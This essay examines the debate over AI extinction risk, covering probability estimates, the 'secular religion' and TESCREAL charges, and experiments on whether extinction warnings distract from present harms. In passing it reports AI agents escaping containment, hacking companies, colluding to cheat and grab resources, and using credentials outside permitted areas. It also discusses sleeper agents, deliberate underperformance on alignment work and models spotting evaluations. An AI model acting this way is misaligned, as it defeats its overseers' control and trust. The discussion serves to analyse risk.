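Alexander's 2023 argument concerns which of two kinds of AI comes first. One could secretly invent weapons that kill everyone, even while people try to stop it. The other could work out how to prevent this, with all the computing power and human help it needed. Alexander expects the second to come first because it has easier conditions. Pessimists answer that the AIs helping with alignment might be sleeper agents that offer a convincing but wrong solution. Alexander thinks much then depends on whether humans could check a solution they could not have found themselves, and on whether AI improves gradually or in a sudden jump.

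In June 2026 he estimated probabilities for the steps. He defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. If companies did only as much safety work as ordinary business incentives encourage, he thinks there would be a 50% chance that the first AIs past that point would want to eliminate humans. Given the safety work companies actually do, he estimates the chance at 20%.

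Alexander's main reason for hope is that millions of copies of an AI no smarter than the best human researchers might solve alignment in time. He also finds today's language models surprisingly friendly and thinks they understand human values well. But alignment may be harder to train for than other work because it has fewer clear right answers, and a misaligned AI might fail at it on purpose. He admits he may be optimistic because he doesn't understand the technical methods well enough to see their flaws.

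The 20% covers only extinction. If humanity survives, Alexander sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. Thirty per cent of the remaining 80% is 24%, so his total for existential catastrophe is about 44%, more than twice the figure he and Pinker were arguing about.

Alexander also thinks that a good alignment team with years to work would leave the risk of extinction 20 percentage points lower than a mediocre team in a hurry. Shulman and Thornley's whole $400 billion package had to lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points to pass a government's cost-benefit test. It is hard to know whether Alexander is right, but if he is even roughly right, concern for people alive today is more than enough to justify the work.

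### What kind of number this is

An insurer who puts the risk of a house fire at one in a thousand is reporting how often similar houses have caught fire, and anyone with the same records can check the figure. Alexander's 20% is a judgement that expresses how confident he is. He should be indifferent between betting on the outcome and betting on drawing the one red ball from a bag of five.

Gold (2026) observes in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that no one has ever seen an AI extinction and no field has a record of predicting them. If a typical mammal species lasts a million years, its chance of dying out in a given decade is one in 100,000. Using this rate to estimate human extinction risk is also a judgement, because no other mammal has tried to build a machine more intelligent than itself.

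In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of this kind are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can support a probability with past cases, or with a well-tested theory of the kind astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. Narayanan and Kapoor found neither for AI extinction, so they regarded the estimates as personal feelings expressed as numbers. They also did not think a forecaster's good record on other questions would help, because skill at predicting rare events is so hard to measure. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.01% chance, and none of them happens. The chance of that result is 37% under the first forecaster's estimates and 99% under the second's. The evidence therefore favours the second by less than three to one, though their estimates differ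 by a factor of a hundred.

The argument returned in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how the resignation of a colleague of Evan Hubinger at Anthropic alarmed the public. Hubinger then put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the percentage made an otherwise wild claim sound scientific. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggested that people who cannot keep track of all the considerations make up a number. Pinker has called such estimates "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins).

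The estimates support some of this criticism. Alexander's 2023 post lists figures from 2% for Aaronson to over 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calling 10% within twenty years a reasonable number to give governments, and on another occasion saying he actually thinks the risk is above 50%. In June 2026 Alexander noticed that he should perhaps lower his own estimate from 20% to 12%, since he saw a 40% chance of an international pause. He kept it at 20%, partly because a pause might only postpone the danger, and added that he might be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

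That is an unusually honest account of how people arrive at these figures, and it means nobody should rely on the difference between 12% and 20%. But a lack of data is equally a reason to doubt a confident estimate near zero. Declining to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement either, because a government that does nothing about a risk has in effect decided that it is small. Words like "unlikely" can also hide a disagreement between someone who means 20% and someone who means one in a million.

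Alexander's worry is also common among people who know the technology. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. The researchers had no past AI extinctions from which to measure the risk, but their agreement makes it hard to dismiss the worry as peculiar to Alexander.

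### How much evidence a warning needs

The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that how much evidence we should demand depends on what we would lose by being wrong. Investigating a false alarm wastes some time and money and perhaps damages a few scientists' reputations, while dismissing a true warning of catastrophe could mean losing everything. Warnings about new technologies will nearly always be speculative, because the danger is new and there is little to measure, so a rule of ignoring speculation would exclude the cases that matter most.

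A precaution that costs C and could prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability that it prevents the loss is greater than C/L. Suppose a programme costs as much as saving 8,000 lives by other means. If it could save eight billion lives, it is worth funding when its chance of success is greater than one in a million.

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, had always worried more about climate change than about AI. In 2026 he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety, because he did not know how worried he should be and the stakes were so high. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he writes that if mathematicians could lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

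Price's argument is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the subject without examining it. It is a weaker reason for expensive action, since nobody knows whether mathematicians can lower the risk by that much, or at all. Alarm can also do harm. Pinker's September letter appeared under the warning that "doomerism may be counterproductive", and any harm a precaution does should be included in C.

If we count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives instead of the eight billion people alive today, the threshold for the same programme falls below one in a trillion. Almost any story passes that test, which leads back to fanaticism. Defenders of AI safety can answer the charge of speculation better by counting only the living, because the threshold then still rules out some of these stories.

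### The evidence from 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This is strong evidence against Pinker's 2023 doubt about exponential improvement. It is much weaker evidence about work that depends on slow physical experiments, and it is not evidence about what the models would do with their abilities.

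Events that summer bear more directly on motives. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, got onto the internet and began hacking other companies in July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. The three writers campaign against building superintelligence, but OpenAI and Hugging Face, one of the companies attacked, have published their own accounts.

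These incidents support Thorstad's second claim, that AI agents will pursue some power that nobody meant them to have. They also weaken his argument from moral understanding, since the agents could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong. They do not establish the third claim, because breaking into a company to cheat on a task is much less extreme than disempowering humanity. Still, it may be hard to say what would stop a far more capable version of such an agent from going further.

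In the same month as METR's report, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. In one test, reported by Help Net Security, engineers weakened the barriers around the model. It used files or credentials from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Developers can evidently reduce bad behaviour they can measure. But Anthropic's rating and Alexander's 20% could both be right, because the rating covers one model with its present abilities and Alexander's estimate is about the first AIs that humans could not stop.

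The low rate is also less reassuring because the model often suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good behaviour weaker evidence of safety, though it doesn't prove bad intentions, since an honest model could also notice an artificial set-up. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, that a dangerous model misbehaves in half of the tests it mistakes for real use, and that a safe one never misbehaves. If no model can recognise a test, one clean result lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 11%. If a dangerous model suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does, the same result lowers the chance only to 19.7%.

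### What would change their minds

Pinker asked for bets on predictions that people can check, but a bet on extinction wouldn't work because nobody could collect. Waiting to see what happens is not much more useful. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 put the chance at maybe 20% that within a year misaligned AI will have ended normal life for most people, whether by killing or enslaving them or through the accompanying damage. Someone who thinks that estimate and one of 1% are equally likely to be right should, after a peaceful year, lower their confidence in the higher estimate only from 50% to 45%. If the two sides made the same forecasts each year, ten peaceful years would lower it to 11%.

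Other observations would be more informative and would come sooner. Pinker should take extinction more seriously if an AI in ordinary use, with no reason to suspect a test, sought power at great cost to people and secretly continued after its developers had tried to train the behaviour away. He should take it more seriously still after a disaster on the scale of what Alexander calls a "warning shot", which would make people as afraid of AI as the attacks of 11 September 2001 made them of terrorism. Alexander estimates a 50% chance of such a disaster before the point of no return.

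Alexander should lower his estimate if AI progress levelled off below the best human experts, or if very capable agents worked for years with wide freedom and little supervision without grabbing resources. The absence of a warning shot should lower it less, because sleeper agents would wait before acting. Pinker could fairly complain that a theory that predicts good behaviour until the catastrophe itself is hard to refute.

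But researchers can test part of it. They can train some models to have hidden goals, then ask colleagues who do not know which models these are to identify them by examining the networks' internal workings. If the colleagues succeeded reliably, even with models that had learned to hide their goals, and then found no hidden goals in the most advanced systems, Alexander would have a good reason to lower his estimate from one in five. If they found hidden goals in those systems that nobody had trained into them, Pinker would have to stop calling the scenario preposterous.

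## The charge that long-term AI safety is a secular religion

Pinker complains that people who predict extinction from AI have too little evidence. Other critics try to explain why people believe the prediction anyway, and their most common explanation is that the belief is a secular religion.

Critics who call long-term AI safety a secular religion may be making one or more of four complaints. They may mean that its ideas resemble religious ones, with an apocalypse, a paradise and a godlike machine, or that those ideas descend from earlier movements, including eugenics. They may also mean that believers behave like a sect with rich patrons, or that no evidence could change believers' minds. Any of these complaints could be true while the others are false, and each would have different consequences for AI safety.

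### From "secular religion" to "the cult of AI"

The charge owes most to Émile Torres, a philosopher who grew up as an evangelical Christian. After leaving the faith, Torres embraced transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres has acknowledged that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". In Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, Torres recalls also being a "true believer" in longtermism and publishing dozens of articles defending it. By the end of 2019, Torres had decided that people could use longtermism to justify extreme actions.

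In the July 2021 Current Affairs essay *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, Torres called longtermism "akin to a secular religion" that worships "future value". Much of the essay was about climate change. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who has funded research on existential risk, had said that climate change would not be an existential risk unless it ran out of control. Torres blamed longtermism for this attitude, arguing that anyone who compares every disaster with an enormous imagined future will think a disaster humanity survives is small.

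In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru widened the target to the seven movements that make up the acronym TESCREAL.

| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should give people far longer lives and new abilities |
| Extropianism | The name of the first organised transhumanist movement, from the late 1980s |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman AI will transform the world, and people should help to bring it about |
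| Cosmism | Humans will merge with technology and spread through the universe |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better; the community grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority |

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres defined a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of these movements. Torres's examples include Bostrom, MacAskill, Yudkowsky, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

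In a paper published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, Gebru and Torres ask why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. Their answer, as Gebru's research institute DAIR puts it on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that the thinking behind this goal is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition". They also accuse developers of using the language of safety to avoid responsibility for harm they are already doing. As Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the paper recommends building systems with a defined purpose, because nobody can design adequate tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. That is a serious engineering argument, and it doesn't depend on any connection between the industry and eugenics.

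Maréchal (2026) revived the charge in September 2026, soon after the resignation at Anthropic had alarmed the public. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, she urged technology policy experts to stop treating the "cult of AI" as too bizarre to discuss. She writes mainly about Musk and other billionaires, who in her view want to make most people superfluous and replace democracy with rule by the rich. In October a Catholic magazine published Sammons's *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith* (2026), which calls the movement "an ape of Catholicism". In November Musk predicted that money won't matter in 2036, and Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, read this as a prophet's vision rather than an economic forecast.

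### An apocalypse and a paradise

The resemblance to religion is real, and scholars noticed it long before the acronym existed. In 2008 Robert Geraci published "Apocalyptic AI," an article about the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. An essay for the Social Science Research Council quotes his description of the "fantastic paradise" they imagined, and adds that in such stories upheaval comes before the new Eden. In *Artificial Religion*, Coeckelbergh (2026) argues that Western religious stories still shape how people think about machines.

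Torres compares the singularity, when AI surpasses human intelligence, to the Rapture, in which Jesus gathers up the faithful. Torres also compares cryonics to resurrection, since people who might die too soon can have their bodies frozen in the hope of being revived. Bostrom has signed up for this. Finally, Torres likens AI to a god that engineers can build if none exists, though they may build a demon instead.

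Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who has worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts much of this. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he finds an older parallel in medieval theology. Theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished what God actually does from the far wider range of things an all-powerful God could do, and imagining that wider range frightened them. Safety researchers draw a similar line between an aligned superintelligence and an unaligned one.

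But Moynihan also points out that a religious apocalypse, unlike human extinction, completes the moral order of the universe, with justice done at the end. After extinction, the universe would carry on with nobody left to care about justice, so someone who only fears extinction lacks the comfort that believers have.

A prediction that resembles a religious one can still be true. In the Gospels, giving sight to the blind is a miracle, and surgeons now do it every day by removing cataracts. But if people find stories of doom and salvation attractive whether or not they are true, we can infer little about whether such a story is true from how many people believe it.

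It also suggests where to look for mistakes. Moynihan distrusts the expectation that an aligned AI will bring history to a final, perfect state, which people should then lock in without further debate. He also notes that theists once believed God had filled the cosmos with life because a full universe was the best kind. Telescopes have found no sign of this life, and some longtermists now see filling the universe with it as humanity's task. Bostrom's calculation of the lives lost by leaving the stars unsettled depends on a similar idea of what makes a universe good. So this kind of bias is a bigger problem for the claim that the future could be vast and good than for the claim that AI could kill us.

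In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) argues that Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for anything that would prevent a utopia of digital posthumans. On that definition, an AI is aligned only if it brings about this utopia. Since the posthumans would then replace our species, Torres calls the field's traditional aims "pro-extinctionist".

The charge is fair against some of the field's founders, whose idea of humanity's potential few people have endorsed, but it fits current research less well. For example, Anthropic measured how often its Mythos model used files outside its permitted area. That test doesn't depend on any belief about posthumans, and a company that only wanted a reliable office assistant would run it too.

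Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects to the religious label more directly in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world, Brennan writes, and if working together for a better one is enough to make a religion, "I'm all for religion." That is a good answer to anyone who uses the word only as an insult, but people may still overestimate the chance of whatever gives their lives meaning.

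### The link to eugenics

Gebru and Torres's argument about descent begins with transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In the 1990s transhumanists gathered on the Extropian mailing list, where Bostrom once wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people. After Torres found the email, Bostrom apologised for its language but, in Torres's account, did not withdraw the claim. Yudkowsky took part in this early movement before founding LessWrong. Many rationalists later became effective altruists, and longtermism grew out of effective altruism.

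Their paper also points to attitudes that persist, such as a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, whom they accuse of scientific racism. In the Truthdig essay, Torres cites a report that leaders of effective altruism tested a member ranking system that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

The TESCREAL account is incomplete as a history of AI. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that it is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands. One of them is older than Huxley's essay. In 1951 Alan Turing said that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage, a view he had reached by thinking about computers.

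Even a complete history of where these ideas came from would not settle whether they are true. Moynihan explains why with a German dispute about the idea of progress. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that progress was a secular form of Christian prophecy, so modern people had no right to it. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea had developed partly because the expected apocalypse did not come, which let people see history as something they made themselves. He added that Christianity had taught people to ask what history was for, and that when they lost their faith they expected progress to give the answer. Blumenberg thought the idea of progress was reasonable but could not answer that question.

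The worry about AI can be overloaded in the same way. Engineers can investigate the claim that a system may do things its makers can't control. But someone can easily slide from that to the very different claim that the system will decide whether the universe has any meaning.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the critics' own rhetoric about secular prophecy to theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. If religious origins discredited an idea, they would discredit this criticism too.

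A belief's origins are still a good reason to suspect it when it has little independent support. If a forecaster offers test results, other people can repeat the tests and ignore the forecaster's background. Alexander's estimate of one in five is a personal judgement, so it is reasonable to ask what shaped it. The question matters even more for values, because no experiment can establish that posthumans would be better than humans.

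In a 2013 dissertation that Ord has praised highly, Nick Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that richer countries are more innovative and their workers more productive, so saving a life there would affect the distant future more. The argument contains no premise about race or heredity, but it ranks lives by their usefulness to a grand project, as eugenicists did. Anyone who accepts its premises should be alarmed by where they lead. If Gebru and Torres are right that these movements inherited ideas from eugenics, people outside them should have much more say over what counts as humanity's potential, though this would not show that superintelligence is safe.

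### Donors and dissenters

In a 2021 essay, Torres tells several stories about how critics were treated. Three colleagues withdrew from joint projects with Torres after what they say was pressure from longtermists. Simon Jenkins, an early effective altruist, posted in the movement's Facebook group to criticise an idea. Within an hour somebody had deleted his post, and an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism had phoned to tell him not to question the movement. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) describes abusive experiments and race science among the rationalists, and argues that this history matters because former members now want the public to trust them about AI.

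Jaiswal reports Gebru and Torres's estimate that a handful of current and former billionaires have given tens of billions of dollars to the whole bundle. The philosopher Alice Crary, in Radical Philosophy's *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, looks at one donor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Before FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its charitable fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill advised. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, had decided years earlier, after a conversation with MacAskill, to earn money in order to give it away.

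Brennan replies that every social movement raises money and courts influential people, and that every large one includes some people who do terrible things. Brennan adds that effective altruists universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud and that their large funders also support charities for people alive today. Much of this is true, but a movement that prides itself on reasoning should be easier to criticise than most, and Jenkins's phone call suggests that effective altruism wasn't.

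Donors' interests do not explain the extinction warnings very well. Tallinn invested early in the AI company DeepMind and co-founded two organisations that warn about existential risk. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave ten million dollars to one of those organisations. The science writer Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* blames the industry for the extinction story, but investors in AI companies have no obvious reason to fund a campaign to close those companies. Donors are more likely to influence which questions researchers study. For example, a donor who made a fortune from technology may fund work on controlling an AI but never think of funding work on who should own it.

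Money and social pressure also make agreement less informative. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to endorse a true warning as a false one. If ten experts independently endorse a warning, the odds that it is true rise about a thousandfold. If nine of them follow the tenth for fear of losing a grant or their friends, the odds only double. The survey of mostly academic researchers that Alexander cites is therefore better evidence than any number of endorsements from one social circle.

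### Beliefs that no evidence could change

Critics have less evidence for this complaint than for the others. In 2021 Torres wrote that people who think the fate of the cosmos is at stake will naturally react strongly against anyone who questions their "sacred dogma", and was not optimistic about persuading them. That may explain why some longtermists treat critics badly, but it does not show that evidence about AI would fail to change their minds.

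The best support for the charge comes from the value calculations. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a vast future is enough to justify the work, no experiment could lower the estimate enough to persuade someone who reasons this way to stop.

Brennan knows of no significant number of people who think superintelligence is almost impossible and devote their lives to its risks anyway. People who work on AI risk generally expect the technology soon and think it dangerous. Brennan also describes a habit of "getting off the crazy train", or refusing to follow an argument once its conclusions become monstrous, though people stop at different points and few can explain their choice. If Brennan is right, people's commitment to AI safety rests on forecasts, which evidence can change.

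Some of these people have changed their minds. Alexander has lowered his estimate of the risk since 2023, Moynihan now thinks he overreached in the conclusion of his book on human extinction, and Torres left the movement. These changes don't refute the charge, since religious people also revise their doctrines and lose their faith. It would be stronger evidence against the charge if someone named in advance the observations that would make them stop working on the problem, and then stopped when those observations came.

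If the charge were true, outsiders should ignore the believers' confidence and examine the arguments for themselves, and they should also worry about violence. The book chapter *Limiting the Dangers of Utopian Hope* compares political ideals to apocalyptic belief because both require faith in a future nobody can foresee. Such hope can give meaning to work for justice, but it has also led to bloodshed.

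In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. The investor Marc Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult", while Yudkowsky condemned the attack and insisted that only law could prevent extinction. One attack can't show what kind of belief lay behind it, because people have committed violence over both well-founded and imaginary fears.

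Torres's stronger example is Yudkowsky's support for military strikes on data centres, even at the risk of nuclear war. Brennan replies that Yudkowsky was describing how to enforce an international treaty, and that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. But when someone asked Yudkowsky how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent AGI, he answered that enough people should survive to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". The long-term framing does affect this answer. Yudkowsky sees an enormous difference between extinction and a war that leaves just enough people to rebuild, while someone who counts only people alive today would see the two as almost equally bad.

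### The same charge against climate scientists

Moynihan notes that opponents of climate policy call climate scientists fanatics and their cause a religion. Climate science, too, resembles religion in that scientists warn of a disaster people have brought on themselves and say we must change our ways before it is too late. Torres thinks these scientists are right and wants climate change to be among the world's highest priorities. So Torres cannot object to AI warnings merely because they predict disaster.

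The important difference is that climate scientists have long temperature records and well-tested physics, while nothing similar exists for AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this lack of evidence, and their objection doesn't depend on a comparison to religion.

The religious comparison still fits some people in AI safety better than it fits climate scientists. These people expect a paradise if the technology goes well, which gives them a motive to believe that it is coming soon. Climate scientists promise nothing like that from cutting emissions. Others in AI safety want only to avoid disaster, and they are in much the same position as climate scientists, but with worse data.

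Brennan extends the climate comparison to argue that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from climate change. Someone who reversed those numbers could remain a longtermist and campaign to ban aeroplanes. Brennan's argument is right about extinction but misses part of Torres's complaint. Climate change could kill or displace millions of people without threatening humanity's survival, and how much that matters compared with a small risk of extinction is a moral question.

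### People who want to build it and people who want to stop it

The acronym covers people with opposite aims. Yudkowsky wants a halt to AI development because he thinks it will kill everyone. Andreessen thinks that those who delay AI will be responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Torres also includes effective accelerationists, who want rapid and unregulated development, in the bundle.

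Torres calls this a family dispute, arguing that both sides want to settle space and build a civilisation of posthumans, and differ mainly about when the world will be ready for superintelligence. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compares the two sides to rival denominations. Moynihan cites a medieval precedent, the Brethren of the Free Spirit, who tried to become divine at once by throwing off all moral restraint, whereas Gregory of Nyssa had warned centuries earlier against reaching perfection too quickly.

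Brennan partly agrees. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice how much they share, such as the belief that citizens should choose their leaders. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique and that our descendants should spread to other stars. Brennan told Religion News Service that "the thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran", and described Bay Area parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct.

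The disagreement does not refute the comparison with religion, since churches often split. It is a bigger problem for Gebru and Torres's explanation of the race to build AGI. A belief shared by the people racing and the people trying to stop them cannot explain the race on its own. Something else must separate the two groups, and money is an obvious candidate. Torres agrees that Microsoft and Google want profits but thinks the ideology matters just as much. To establish this, Torres would have to show that the companies would have behaved differently without the ideology.

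The label is also a poor guide to policy. A legislator who learns that a witness is a "TESCREAList" still doesn't know whether the witness will support a ban on superintelligence or oppose any regulation. Brennan points out that Torres supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research. On the most important policy question, Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen. Their reasons differ, since Torres believes that even a successful superintelligence would push our species aside, but it is hard to call Yudkowsky's conclusion about the danger a symptom of faith when Torres shares it.

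### Alice Crary on injustice

Crary's main objection does not depend on any likeness to religion. She thinks longtermists use a method that prevents them from seeing injustice.

Longtermists assume that we can assess people's wellbeing from an impartial standpoint and compare totals across countries and centuries. Crary argues that nobody can recognise an injustice from that standpoint. To understand why a group is poor or exposed to violence, and what others owe it, we have to know its history and how particular institutions keep it in that position. An abstract total leaves these out. Longtermists therefore favour remedies that fit existing institutions, which in her view explains their appeal to wealthy donors.

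She gives climate policy as an example. Ord and MacAskill discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions, but she says they hardly consider that the economy itself may have to change. They also treat the suffering climate change already causes as less urgent than extinction, although that suffering falls most heavily on racialised and Indigenous people whom earlier injustices made vulnerable.

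The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, suggests a simpler correction. He would give up the emphasis on extinction and go back to reducing poverty, which he thinks is as likely to improve the long run as almost anything else. Crary rejects this because Singer would keep the method. She thinks movements against racism and environmental destruction have long worked for a liveable future, and that longtermists wrongly present concern for the future as their own discovery.

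Some effective altruists answer that they can evaluate social movements or use historical evidence. Crary says their impartial standpoint prevents this, which seems too strong. A researcher can study how an institution harms people and include the results in a comparison of policies, and MacAskill's warnings about AI-assisted coups are about the structure of power. But her objection does point to something a total leaves out even when all the numbers are right. Two policies might save the same number of lives while only one compensates people for what others took from them.

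Her argument challenges the claim that preventing AI from killing everyone should outrank movements for justice. It does not make superintelligence less dangerous, and an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people she wants to help. But defenders of AI safety cannot avoid her challenge by counting only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley value lives by what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death, and richer people can pay more. By that measure, protecting a rich country is worth more than protecting an equally populous poor one, even if the rich country grew rich at the poor one's expense.

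## The Zurich experiments on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Crary objects to the way longtermists rank the world's problems. A more common complaint is that their warnings about extinction distract from harm AI is already doing. In 2023 the editors of *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

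Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but the complaint is also about laws, research and money, which a survey can't measure.

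### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from news articles, interviews and blog posts:

1. Discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.
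2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harm AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from that harm.

They reject most of the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives dominate policy debates in other industries too, usually by playing down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

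Some of this evidence is out of date, since Newsom signed a law on the most advanced models a year later. One co-author, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. But Uuk and his co-authors are right that companies don't always benefit from talk of extinction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued, as the critics do, that current problems deserved our full attention.

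The second premise requires a difficult comparison, because extinction warnings distract from present harms only if those harms get less attention than they would have without the warnings. Attention to both could grow every year and the critics could still be right, since attention to present harms might otherwise have grown faster. If attention to present harms fell, something other than the warnings might be the cause.

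"Attention" can also mean what the public worries about, what politicians and companies make rules about, what researchers study, or what donors pay for. Voters might worry about deepfakes as much as ever while their government assigns all its AI specialists to bioweapons, so anyone claiming that attention has shifted needs separate evidence for each kind.

### What people read and how they answered

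Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, an online research service. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once.

One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

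In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. They then realised that this question combined several judgements, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third experiment, they asked all three questions.

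The table shows how extinction headlines changed people's answers. The figures in brackets are p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce a result at least that large. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass that threshold by chance even if all were false. They adjusted the p-values to account for this.

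| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
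| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven figures for present harms are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. If the headlines had distracted people from these harms, the figures should be negative. In February, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms.

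The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which just misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Proponents of the distraction argument could fairly cite it. But the effect did not recur in June. Judging by the unadjusted p-value, the true change in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The experiments also differed. Half of the May participants were British, and each person rated one statement of each kind, while in June everyone rated every statement. The article does not establish whether either difference explains the conflicting results.

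In every group in the June experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Someone who accepts the long-term framing would consider the end of humanity incomparably worse than biased software. A ten-point scale leaves little room to express that difference, but nothing in these answers suggests that reading the headlines led participants to adopt the framing.

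### What a few headlines cannot show

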